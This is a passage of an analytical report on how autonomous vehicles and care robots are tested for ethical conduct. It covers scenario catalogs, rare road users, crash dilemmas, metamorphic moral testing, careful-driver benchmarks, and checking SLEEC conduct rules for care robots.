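| CommonRoad | More than 60,000 scenarios | Open-source research project | Online platform |
| Waymo's library | More than 13,000 concrete scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix | Waymo | In-house |
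| SYNERGIES | A network of existing and new catalogs | European consortium of carmakers and research bodies | Shared data space and marketplace, under development |

The catalogs' sizes are not comparable because a Safety Pool entry, like the one for the child and the van, contains ranges, while a Waymo scenario fixes every value. Safety Pool's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) leaves the choice of values to each user. Two companies could therefore run different tests from the same entry, one with the child appearing at 8 m and the other with the child never appearing closer than 20 m.

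The Safety Pool scenario database comes closest to the neutral catalog that the German Ethics Commission wanted manufacturers to contribute to. *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023) reports that a university co-founded it and that more than 500 organizations had enrolled by early 2023. Safety Pool is also linked to official approval. The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* describes how researchers working for Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency develop scenarios, store them in Safety Pool and prepare training for the agency's engineers.

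The catalog's most important difference from the commission's idea is that members may keep private libraries that no other organization can see. A carmaker that discovers an embarrassing failure can therefore keep it from competitors and the public. A voluntary catalog probably could not have attracted so many members without this option, and only a law could require companies to share their failures.

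European projects have moved away from a central catalog. SUNRISE, a €13.5 million project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025 according to ERTICO, set out to connect separate databases. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, lists a library of open-access test cases among SUNRISE's outputs. SYNERGIES continues the work with partners that include BMW, Renault, Stellantis and Toyota. Each owner keeps control of its data, and users can search across the catalogs. This is more realistic than asking owners to hand over their scenarios, but the catalogs need a common vocabulary. If one catalog uses the tag "wheelchair user" and another files the same person under "pedestrian", a search for wheelchair users will miss the second catalog's entries.

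The safety framework that Zhang, Khastgir and colleagues describe in *SUNRISE* also feeds operating data back into testing, so incidents on the road can become new scenarios. The German commission wanted this feedback too. Privacy law is one obstacle, because recordings of incidents usually show real people. *Entwicklung eines Konzepts und Lastenhefts für eine Szenariendatenbank zur Bewertung der Sicherheitswirkung*, a German specification for a national scenario database, therefore examines when it may process personal data, including what happens if somebody withdraws consent.

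German law currently leaves the scenario catalog to the manufacturer. However, according to the text on Verkehrslexikon, if the operating area can have environmental conditions, such as weather, that no test can reproduce, the manufacturer must submit evidence that the car handles them safely. A similar rule for people would be useful, since a manufacturer that has never tested its car with a guide dog or a mobility scooter could then at least be asked why it expects the car to cope.

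### Rare road users

Testers often sample test runs in proportion to how often each situation occurs, which gives a fair estimate of the overall crash rate. Neurohr and colleagues (2020) point out that this method relies on the assumption that frequent situations are also the relevant ones, and that it can miss rare but critical combinations.

Sampling test scenarios in proportion to how often they occur puts uncommon road users at a disadvantage. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, and a tester samples 10,000 pedestrian encounters this way. About five will involve a wheelchair user. A car that hits all five and nobody else passes 99.95% of its tests. A car that hits one wheelchair user in five on average has a 33% chance of hitting none during the tests. If the tester instead set aside 300 runs, 3% of the total, for wheelchair users, the second car would hit about 60 of them,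 and the problem would be obvious.

The frequencies can also be misleading. If wheelchair users avoid a street because its curbs are too high, the recordings will show few of them, and the cars that drive there will get little testing with them. That testing may be inadequate if the city later lowers the curbs and more wheelchair users start using the street.

Kusano and colleagues sort Waymo's scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, without weighting them by frequency, and compare the car with a model of an attentive human driver in each group. The car has to do at least as well as the model in every group, so good results with trucks cannot make up for bad ones with pedestrians. This safeguard works only between groups. A group contains about 370 scenarios on average. If two of these involved wheelchair users and the car hit both, it could still match the model by avoiding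 two collisions with other pedestrians that the model failed to avoid.

Their treatment of children shows that a finer distinction is possible. They count a collision with a child as serious if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians, because a car's front is more dangerous to a small body. A tester can apply this threshold only if the entry specifies that the pedestrian is a child. This does not conflict with the German ban on weighing personal features, because the tester, not the car, takes age into account.

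Waymo does not vary every object's appearance in these tests, because that could multiply the number of scenarios by hundreds or thousands. It tests separately whether the sensors recognize different kinds of road user, and infers that the car will respond equally well to different versions of the same kind. This inference seems safe for the color of a van, but for pedestrians it depends on whether the software detects children as reliably as adults, and dark-skinned people as reliably as light-skinned people. Developers can measure these detection rates, and a regulator should ask for them before accepting one mannequin as a stand-in for all pedestrians.

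Generated scenarios could help because a computer can easily produce many with wheelchair users, but so far they mostly haven't. Zhou and colleagues find that most generators built on two common kinds of image and trajectory model leave out the diversity of vulnerable road users. One exception is ChatScene, which uses a language model and includes pedestrians who cross illegally. Zhou and colleagues relied on published descriptions of the tools and did not count what the tools produce, so they show that the pattern exists but not how large it is.

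Their own scoring system has the same blind spot. They rate a generator's coverage of vulnerable road users with the formula

score = 0.6 · (types of road user / 2) + 0.4 · (types of behavior / 5)

The two types of road user are pedestrians and riders of two-wheelers. The five behaviors are crossing legally, crossing illegally, emerging from behind an obstacle, riding on the sidewalk and crossing in a group. Neither list distinguishes people by age or health, so a generator that produces only healthy adults can get the maximum score.

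Zhou and colleagues also offer an ethics and safety checklist, which covers bias, privacy, physically impossible scenarios, transparency and alignment with safety standards. An assessor scores each item 0, 1 or 2. For bias, the checklist rightly has the assessor check whether the scenarios are balanced across geography, demographics and traffic conditions. But the suggested evidence is several regions, a balance of day and night, and a balance of weather. None of this concerns demographics, so an assessor who followed it could give 2 points to a generator whose scenarios include no children or old people. Adding "age groups" and "mobility aids" to the evidence would fix most of this problem.

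People who are missing from the data can sometimes supply the scenarios themselves. Highways News' *World's first open online platform gives public a voice in safety* reports that the University of Warwick has opened Safety Pool Studio, a website where members of the public design road scenarios from their own experience. A wheelchair user could enter the dropped curb that forces her to cross between parked cars, which an expert might never think of. This is a good idea, but the people with the most to contribute may be the least likely to use the website, and someone still has to run the tests.

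### Whether to include dilemmas

Waymo sees little use in adding to its tests many crashes that its model driver could not have avoided, because the car and the model would both fail. That is reasonable for counting collisions but less convincing for injuries, since a car that cannot avoid hitting a child can still slow down enough to hit her at 10 km/h instead of 30.

In a dilemma, every available action seriously harms someone, and the car's choice affects who that is. The best reason to include dilemmas in a catalog is that the car will do something in them whether or not anyone has tested it. For example, Geisslinger's planner would steer a car with failed brakes into an uninvolved man on the sidewalk. A single simulated run would reveal this. One could also work it out from the planner's formula, but most manufacturers don't publish theirs. German law also seems to allow both a car that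 always brakes in its lane and one that steers toward the smaller group, and without simulated runs neither the authority nor the buyer could tell which of these a car would do.

Opponents can reply that many dilemmas disappear if the entry begins a few seconds earlier. Suppose a child appears 8 m ahead of a car traveling at 30 km/h, with a cyclist alongside. The car needs 11 m to stop, so it must hit the child or swerve into the cyclist. At 20 km/h it would need 6 m and could stop in time. Starting the entry 50 m earlier, instead of when the child appears, changes the test from whom the car hits to whether it slows down beside a row of parked vans, and testing for that will protect far more children.

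Dilemmas also depend on knowledge that cars lack. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving conceded in 2017 that no system yet had all the information it would need to assess the consequences of a crash reliably. Sensors have improved since then, but a car can still only estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, while a dilemma stipulates that one person will die on the left and three on the right. The commission also held that nobody can standardize a choice between lives, so a tester would have no agreed answer to compare with the car's.

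*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group advising the European Commission, considers risk and dilemmas together. It makes 20 recommendations, and Robohub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021) lists "Road Safety, Risk, Dilemmas" as one of its three topics. It also makes sense for a catalog to treat a dilemma as an extreme case of dividing risk. Its entries could shift the probabilities gradually from an everyday overtaking maneuver to a certain collision, so that a tester can see where the car's behavior changes.

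On balance, a catalog should include some dilemmas, but testers should record what the car does without passing or failing it. A few dozen dilemmas would be enough to compare manufacturers and to notice when a software update changes a car's behavior. Each test should begin early enough for cautious driving to avoid the dilemma, and these tests should not take time away from testing on ordinary streets.

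The "Molly problem", posed by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is a better use of that time. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses (ITU, 2021). The ITU asked the public what the car should have recorded. The car does not have to choose between Molly and another victim. People need to find out whether the car detected her, when it did so and whether it slowed down, and a tester can put all of that into a catalog entry today.

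## Deciding what counts as a pass in a morally weighty scenario

A tester can record when a car detected Molly and how much it slowed, but someone still has to decide whether that was good enough. The verdict is often easy, because a car that could have stopped for the child behind the van should have. The verdict is much harder when the car must hit one of two people, or when it could break a traffic rule to get past a cyclist, because people disagree about the right answer. Researchers and regulators have still tried to reach a verdict by comparing two runs of the same car, comparing the car with a careful human driver, asking experts, and training a program on people's judgments.

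### Comparing two runs

Software testers often don't know the correct output for a given input. Someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 37.3°, but knows it equals the sine of 142.7°. If the program gives two different results, it has a bug, although the tester can't tell which result is wrong. Checking the results of different runs against each other in this way is called metamorphic testing, and the rule that links the runs is a metamorphic relation.

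In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to unavoidable crashes. They drew four moral principles from the German commission's rules, two psychological theories of values, and public surveys, then wrote a relation for each principle.

| Principle | Relation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | r(s₁) = r(s₂) ∧ p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂) → π(s₁) = π(s₂) | If two scenarios differ only in personal features, the car drives the same way in both. |
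| Humans before animals | c(s) = (human, pet) → Pr[hits human] < Pr[hits pet] | The car is less likely to hit the human than the pet. |
| Fewest casualties | l₁(s) < l₂(s) → casualties ≤ l₁(s) | The car hits no more people than are in the emptier lane. |
| Law-abiding people first | v₁(s) ∧ ¬v₂(s) → Pr₁[hits human] > Pr₂[hits human] | If only the people in lane 1 are breaking traffic rules, the car is more likely to hit someone there. |

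Here s is a scenario and π(s) is the path the car drives in it. The letter p stands for protected features such as age, gender, skin tone and height, and r for everything else, such as speed.

Equal treatment is the only one of the four relations that compares two runs. It matches rule 9 of the German commission, which bans distinctions based on personal features, and a tester can check it without taking a view on who should be hit. The other three relations each apply within a single scenario, which the tester may have to repeat to estimate the probabilities, and each assumes a moral judgment. Metamorphic testing therefore avoids the moral dispute only for equal treatment.

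Two of the formulas would fail a car that always stops in time. One requires the car to be less likely to hit the human than the pet, but this car has a probability of 0 of hitting either. The other requires the car to hit rule-breakers more often than law-abiding people, but this car hits neither. Applying both formulas only to runs in which the car hits a person or pet would fix this.

The equal-treatment relation also needs adjusting, because German drivers must take special care near children. A car that slows down for a child but not for an adult should pass, even though its two paths differ. A tester could start both runs at the same speed, at a point where the collision is already unavoidable, and allow a small tolerance. A car that hits the child and the adult in the same way would still pass, so the relation can only supplement an ordinary criterion such as "no contact".

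The relation on casualties is hard to reconcile with rule 9's ban on offsetting victims. Suppose a car is heading for three people in its lane while a cyclist waits at a light in the next lane. To pass the test, the car has to hit the cyclist, who may well count as uninvolved.

Rule 9 does not directly exclude favoring people who obey the rules, because crossing on red is conduct, not a personal feature. But the relation goes further than Geisslinger's planner, which only gives less weight to a rule-breaker's risk. Under the relation, a car fails if it is equally likely to hit either person.

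The evidence for this relation is also weak. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which a girl crosses on red in front of the car while an elderly woman crosses on green in the next lane. In that survey, 86% of respondents chose to drive straight on and hit the girl. Tang and colleagues infer broad support for protecting people who obey traffic law, but the respondents may have disliked swerving into someone. The two pedestrians differ in age, whether they obeyed the signal, and whether the car must swerve to hit them, so we cannot tell from the answers which difference mattered.

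Another of their sources is the Moral Machine, an online survey by the MIT Media Lab that asked visitors whom a car should spare in a crash. It collected millions of decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, though visitors to a website are not a representative sample. *Nature* published the results in 2018. Almost everyone put humans before pets, and most preferred to spare more lives. Respondents also tended to spare the young over the old, which rule 9 forbids. Tang and colleagues were right not to write a relation for that preference, but leaving it out means that they used more than popularity to choose which principles to test a car on.

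### Crashes at 100 km/h

To run these tests, Tang and colleagues describe each scenario in a short text file that specifies the map, the car and its starting position, and each pedestrian's stock character, position and speed. A program then changes one item, runs the original and altered versions in a simulator, and saves any pair that violates a relation. In their sample, a man called Presley walks at a speed of 1.0 and a woman called Pamela at 0.8. A tester who swaps the two characters must keep the original speed at each position, or the car may react to the change in speed.

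Tang and colleagues tried the method on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial simulator. In one test, a woman stood on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl stood in the lane to the left. The car started too fast to stop, for example at 100 km/h, and tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. In another test, the car hit a pedestrian and spared a boar. Tang and colleagues treat both results as moral problems.

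At 100 km/h a car covers 28 m in a second. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 62 m to stop. If the woman is 30 m ahead, the system has just over a second to get around her. A system that always swerves left in an emergency would hit the girl because of where she is standing, whatever her age. A system might also hit her because it failed to detect her. Tang and colleagues mention research on detection software that found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults.

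Swapping the two people's positions would help separate these explanations. If the car then hits the woman on the left, the lane decided the outcome. The paper does not report a swap. The equal treatment relation requires a pair of runs, so one scene containing two people is not enough to test it.

Why the car hit the pedestrian matters less in the boar scenario. If the car could have steered toward either the boar or the pedestrian, hitting the pedestrian breaches rule 7, whether the system ranked the two wrongly or never ranked them. But the tester first has to show that both paths were physically possible at that speed, because a car without enough tire grip to take the other path would have hit the pedestrian whatever the system decided.

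Slower tests would reveal more about equal treatment. At 40 km/h the car can stop, and a tester can compare where it stops for an adult and for a child in the same place. If it stops 4 m short of the adult and 1 m short of the child, it is giving the child less protection, and the tester can conclude this without resolving a moral dilemma. A car that approaches a zebra crossing at 100 km/h has already failed, whereas cars routinely approach pedestrians at around 40 km/h.

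### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles are meant to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on June 17, 2026, contains a draft with ten principles. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives September 9 as the closing date for comments.

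The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers overall, but they agreed on little else. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so "careful and competent" is a stricter standard. When an earlier government proposed that stricter standard, 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against. Participants in six public workshops moderately supported it but often found the phrase ambiguous.

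The UK Government decided against a numerical target, mainly because self-driving vehicles will cover too few miles for some years to show whether they meet one. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Figures from abroad help only partly. The consultation cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States, but the benchmark there is closer to an average driver than to a careful one.

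The draft therefore describes behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. Its standard would be a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

This format can cover moral requirements that a formula captures poorly. An examiner can fail a car for edging toward someone on a crossing even if it never comes within 3 m of them. Under the seventh draft principle, vehicles should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people, and the first principle brings in the Highway Code, which includes a rule against harassment. The drawback is that two examiners may disagree about what is considerate, and a manufacturer will want to know in advance what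 examiners expect.

Under the sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the earlier example, where automated cars cut total deaths in a region but raised pedestrian deaths, a manufacturer could argue that the increase was proportionate. The consultation's explanation is stricter because it rules out any overall improvement at the expense of a group's safety. The final statement should use the stricter wording.

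The standard gives hardly any guidance on choosing between victims. Under the sixth principle, the vehicle should minimize potential harm, but the principle doesn't specify how to add up harm to different people. Two careful drivers facing the same choice might steer in opposite directions in the last second, and a court might blame neither.

### Which careful driver?

The new UN regulation has almost the same standard, with the adjectives reversed. After the June 2026 vote, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, went out to the contracting countries on July 30, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. For a parallel global technical regulation, each participating country, including the United States, either takes it into its own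 law or explains why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Proposed guidance, summarized in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies this standard. The manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviors or a combination, and no approach is presumed better than another. Manufacturers would therefore have a large say in choosing the driver their systems are compared with.

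An older regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how much depends on that choice. It contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver, which help to decide whether a human could have prevented a given crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in the United States in which another car had cut in abruptly. It replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with the models' responses.

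| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | The other car is more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane | The predicted paths of the two cars conflict |
| Braking | After 1.15 s, and only if a collision is less than 2 s away; 7.6 m/s² | In proportion to the danger; up to 6 m/s² |
| Compared with the human drivers | Later in 27 of 34 events, by a median of 0.5 s across all 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 events, by a median of 0.7 s across all 38 |
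| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

(The first model did not brake at all in the other four events, and none of them ended in a crash.)

The human drivers avoided all 38 crashes, though they had not been chosen for their skill. About two-thirds were under 35. At 100 km/h, a half-second delay adds 14 m before the car begins to brake. If a regulator used the first model, a system could hit the other car in those three events and the crashes would count as unpreventable. The second model can be too strict. It once braked for a car two lanes away, so a system judged against it could fail for a crash that no attentive person would have prevented.

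Olleja and colleagues want better models, and engineers can probably build them for cut-ins. But both existing models can only brake, and the regulation applies them to three situations involving a vehicle ahead. Everybody benefits when the car avoids such a crash, but a model of this kind doesn't help when an action that benefits one person harms another.

### Passing a cyclist across a solid line

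Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked experts about a case of that kind. They invited 35 people who work on automated vehicles and interviewed 18, of whom 12 were academics and six worked in industry. Each watched a video in which an automated car, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. The road has a solid double yellow line, which forbids crossing, and no legal place to pass is in sight. The opposite lane is empty for the moment.

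The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 types, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety, while those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons. Only one expert said the car *should* stay behind, and that expert was also the only one with a legal background. At least six said it should overtake, because a slow car might frustrate other drivers, tempt them into risks or make the cyclist nervous.

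These answers don't amount to a six-to-one vote on what the car should do, because the experts were asked what the people in the scene would do next. Some added what the car ought to do without being asked. Several predicted that a human driver would take over and pass the cyclist, which can't happen in a car without a driver. One pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist riding slower than 10 mph, so the experts were not all assuming the same law. The paper also cites one expert among those who wanted the car to overtake, but later describes the same person as favoring strict obedience to rules on principle.

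Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should come first and that a car may break a traffic rule when obeying it would undermine more important values. Putting safety first is difficult to apply as a test because some experts thought it safer to stay behind, while others thought it safer not to hold up traffic.

A calculation can settle part of this. Suppose the automated car drives at 40 km/h and the cyclist rides at 20 km/h. If the car pulls out 10 m behind her and returns 10 m ahead of her, it spends nearly five seconds in the opposite lane and covers about 53 m. An oncoming car at 50 km/h would cover another 66 m in that time. The automated car therefore needs to see about 120 m of empty road, so a road that is "empty for the moment" is not enough. If it stays behind her for 2 km instead, the passenger loses three minutes.

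A tester could turn this into a pass criterion by allowing the car to cross the line only if it can see 120 m of clear road, leaves the cyclist 1.5 m of space and has already followed her for 30 seconds. The interviews help explain why such an exception might be justified and which concerns it should cover, but they don't supply the numbers. Crossing the line would still be illegal unless a legislature wrote the exception into the traffic code, as Britain has done for slow cyclists. The legislature should hear from cyclists first, since the study relied on experts to say how it feels to have a car behind you.

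### The Ethical Decision Head

Researchers can collect verdicts and train a program to imitate them instead of writing down reasons. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Ethical Decision Head* for crashes that braking cannot prevent. Their program chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The researchers first wrote a codebook of rules for constructing scenarios and labeling the correct action in each. Its utilitarian rule is to hit the fewest pedestrians, and its Kantian rule is always to stay on course, so as never to use a person as a means. Two people applied the codebook to the scenarios, and the team revised it where the two disagreed. The final set had 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, each described by 40 numbers such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

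Separately, two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these ethical theories, looked at pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned to give each outcome a score R that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model gives a 73% probability that a rater will choose A. The driving program was then trained until its actions scored well. The learned score made up 70% of its reward, and basic safety constraints made up the remaining 30%. Chatbot developers use much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

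The program trained with human feedback chose the utilitarian action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They think the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the program learned the ethics people practice.

Faulty training would explain the results at least as well. Swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the program trained on human feedback never did it. A program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. Raters who admire self-sacrifice have no obvious reason to accept swerving right but never left, so the training probably went wrong. The 90.3% is also unimpressive, because the pedestrian counts are among the 40 numbers, and one line of code that picks the lowest count should get every scenario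 right. It also cannot be a score on 40 scenarios, since each one would count for 2.5%, so the two accuracy figures may not come from the same test.

The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues sensibly treat this only as a check that the software works, because the correct answer never changed. They acknowledge that they kept no statistics on how often the coders agreed, and they present the preferences as those of two people, not of humanity.

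More raters would help, but the program still could not brake, even to soften an unavoidable impact. And if an authority used a reward model to grade cars, a manufacturer whose car failed would get a low score with no explanation. The codebook is a much better basis for a pass criterion. Its utilitarian rule conflicts with the ban on offsetting victims, but anyone can read the rule and point out the conflict.

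### Who answers for the verdict

| Source of the verdict | What it can express | What it leaves out | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two runs | Equal treatment of different people | Whether the treatment is good enough | Whoever chose the relations |
| Careful and competent driver | Skill, caution and consideration | Choices between victims | The approval authority, and the manufacturer if it picks the model |
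| Expert reasons | Exceptions and the reasons for them | Thresholds | Nobody, until a lawmaker adopts them |
| Learned preferences | Judgments people find hard to put into words | Reasons | Nobody clearly, since the raters only compared pairs |

The British arrangement has the clearest answer to the last question. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle may drive itself, must have particular regard to the safety principles, and must publish an annual report on the vehicles' performance. If the vehicles turn out to drive aggressively around pedestrians, Parliament can question the secretary about it.

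An examiner who already watches a car approach a zebra crossing could easily test for equal treatment by repeating the run with an adult, a child and a wheelchair user at the curb, and comparing when the car starts to slow down and where it stops. The relations on casualties and law-abiding pedestrians should not be part of the pass mark unless a legislature votes for them.

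## Conduct rules for care robots, weapons and AI assistants

A tester at a zebra crossing can learn a lot from where a car stops and how fast it was going. Physical measurements capture much less of what matters in a home. A robot that helps an old woman get dressed can keep a safe distance, never hurt her and still humiliate her by opening the curtains while she is undressed. Its rules need terms such as "undressed", "refuses" and "distressed", and the people who write them have to find a way for a machine to detect each one.

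Researchers at the University of York and their collaborators have developed a format for writing conduct rules. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe a five-stage method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Their example is a robot that helps people who live at home get dressed. It has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, and receives data from a smart watch that detects falls. It can also control the lights and curtains and call a human support team.

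In the first stage, users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers collect the principles that matter for this robot. Townsend and colleagues start from seven basic duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed without ranking them, such as keeping promises and not harming others. They add principles from law and AI guidelines, including autonomy and privacy. In the second stage, the group replaces each principle with something the robot can act on. For example, they replace autonomy with consent, which the robot can obtain by voice recognition. This produces a simple rule that the robot opens the curtains if the user asks it to.

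In the third stage, the group looks for harm that the simple rule could do. Here it could expose the user to the neighbors while she is undressed. In the fourth stage, the group decides which principle matters more in that situation and writes an exception, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. In the fifth stage, the group checks the longer rule for new problems. The refusal could upset her badly, so the group adds a second exception.

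| User's state when she asks | What the robot does | Principle that prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains | Autonomy |
| Undressed and calm | Keeps them closed and explains | Privacy |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens the curtains | Avoiding harm |

The first exception is hard to defend as it stands. The privacy at stake is the woman's own, and an adult may decide to have the curtains open while she is in her underwear. A human carer would probably offer her a robe and then do as she asked. The second exception partly fixes this, but it rewards distress, because the robot opens the curtains for a woman who shouts but not for one who wants the same thing and quietly accepts the refusal. It would be better for the robot to warn her that people can see in, ask whether she is sure, and then obey. A "yes" from a user with dementia may mean less, and the group would have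 to reconsider the rule for that case.

Townsend and colleagues do not expect any list of exceptions to be complete. They mention that the robot could open the curtains at night if the lights are off. Another of their rules has it close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or above. The group stops when another round would not increase its confidence in the rule. Because the principles have no fixed ranking, a second group could work just as carefully and reach the opposite rule about the curtains.

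### "When", "then" and "unless"

To make such rules checkable, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define a small language. The lawyers, ethicists and psychologists who helped design it preferred its wording to the "if–then–else" of ordinary programming. An author first lists events, such as a request, and measures, which are values the robot can look up at any moment. A measure can be a yes or no, a number, or a step on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. The curtain rule could then read:

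when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
unless undressed then ExplainRefusal
unless distressed then OpenCurtains within 1 minute

The last exception that applies takes priority, so if the user is both undressed and distressed, the robot opens the curtains. A rule writer can also add "otherwise" and a fallback in case the time limit runs out. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' main example, a firefighting drone that starts filming near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds; otherwise, it must fly home.

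The time limits are the part most like the temporal logic of traffic rules, and they need the same care. Every prohibition must have a time limit so that it doesn't disable an action forever. But if an author sets a ten-minute ban on opening the curtains, it may end while the user is still half dressed.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier formal versions of the curtain rule treated "unless" as "or", which becomes inconsistent once there are two exceptions. Let A be "the robot opens the curtains", B "the user is undressed" and C "the user is distressed". Suppose the user is undressed and calm, and the curtains stay closed. Then "A or B or C" is true, so the robot has complied, but "(A or B) and (A or C)" is false, so it has broken the rule. The paper avoids this by giving each exception its own action and a fixed place in the chain.

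An operational design domain (ODD) could not replace this chain. Its conditions can depend on one another, but they only determine whether the robot is inside or outside the domain. An ODD that excluded undressed users would exclude everyone a dressing robot is meant to help. With "unless", the robot keeps working and changes only what it does about the curtains. The rule can also make the robot explain itself and can let one concern override another.

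### Sensing privacy, consent and distress

Each measure in a rule still needs a sensor behind it. The stand-ins and sensors below come from the two York papers.

| Concern | Stand-in | How the robot detects it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The user is undressed | Cameras | The robot films her to protect her from being seen |
| Consent | A spoken or typed "yes" | Voice recognition, touch screen | She agrees to everything, or did not understand the question |
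| Distress | A level of agitation | Heart rate, facial expression, tone of voice | Her heart rate rises because she has just stood up |

Designers can make a care robot less intrusive through their choice of sensor. Townsend and colleagues note that an infrared motion sensor intrudes less than a camera. But in their example, the robot calls the support team by video only if the user is fully dressed, and a less detailed sensor will be worse at recognizing whether she is.

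Because real distress is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most reports of distress wrong. Suppose undressed users ask for open curtains 1,000 times and are highly distressed in 20 of those cases. A detector that recognizes 90% of real distress and gives false alarms in 5% of the other cases will produce 18 correct reports and 49 false alarms. The robot would open the curtains 67 times, and in almost three out of four of those cases the user would not be highly distressed. A rule writer who looked only at the wording would think the second exception was for rare emergencies.

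Consent also changes over time. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient's consent changes to partial tracking during a walk, one rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue, so the software gets stuck. A patient would expect the withdrawal to take effect immediately, and the rules have to give it priority explicitly.

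### Checking the rules against one another

People from different professions wrote these rules, so some rules will clash. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) built a tool that translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to search for possible sequences of events. They tried it on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forestry drone and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, had written the rules and reviewed them by hand.

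| Fault | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot must keep a fallen patient company, but must not do so when it calls support | 20 |
| Redundancy | Two rules already make the robot open the curtains within 20 minutes, and a third allows it 30 | 8 |
| Too restrictive | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can never stay for 30 | 2 |
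| Gap | The robot need not open the curtains while the user is undressed, but no rule forbids it | 38 |

(The paper's abstract gives a total of 62, but its detailed results add up to 68.)

The check took less than a minute for each system. The conflicts were easy to miss because each involved only two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances. Most of the repairs added a rule. The car's team started with 19 rules and added 20 more.

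Gaps were the most common fault, and finding them takes the most human help. Somebody first has to describe a bad outcome, and the solver then looks for a way to reach it without breaking a rule, so it will not find a harm that nobody thought of. People also have to decide whether an outcome is bad. One group had to discuss whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health, a question about autonomy. Six of the tool's warnings about gaps were spurious. Feng and colleagues kept the rule writers separate from the people who built the tool, but the rule writers also co-authored the paper, so outsiders might find the results harder to use.

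*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of what a check can uncover. Its prototype robot helps a person with mild impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call within two minutes. After a fall, it must call within four minutes if the person agrees, and otherwise must not call for four minutes.

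Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off. The robot must call for help by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. Worse, the check also found that the rule forbids the robot to call for help when a man is unconscious, because he cannot agree to it.

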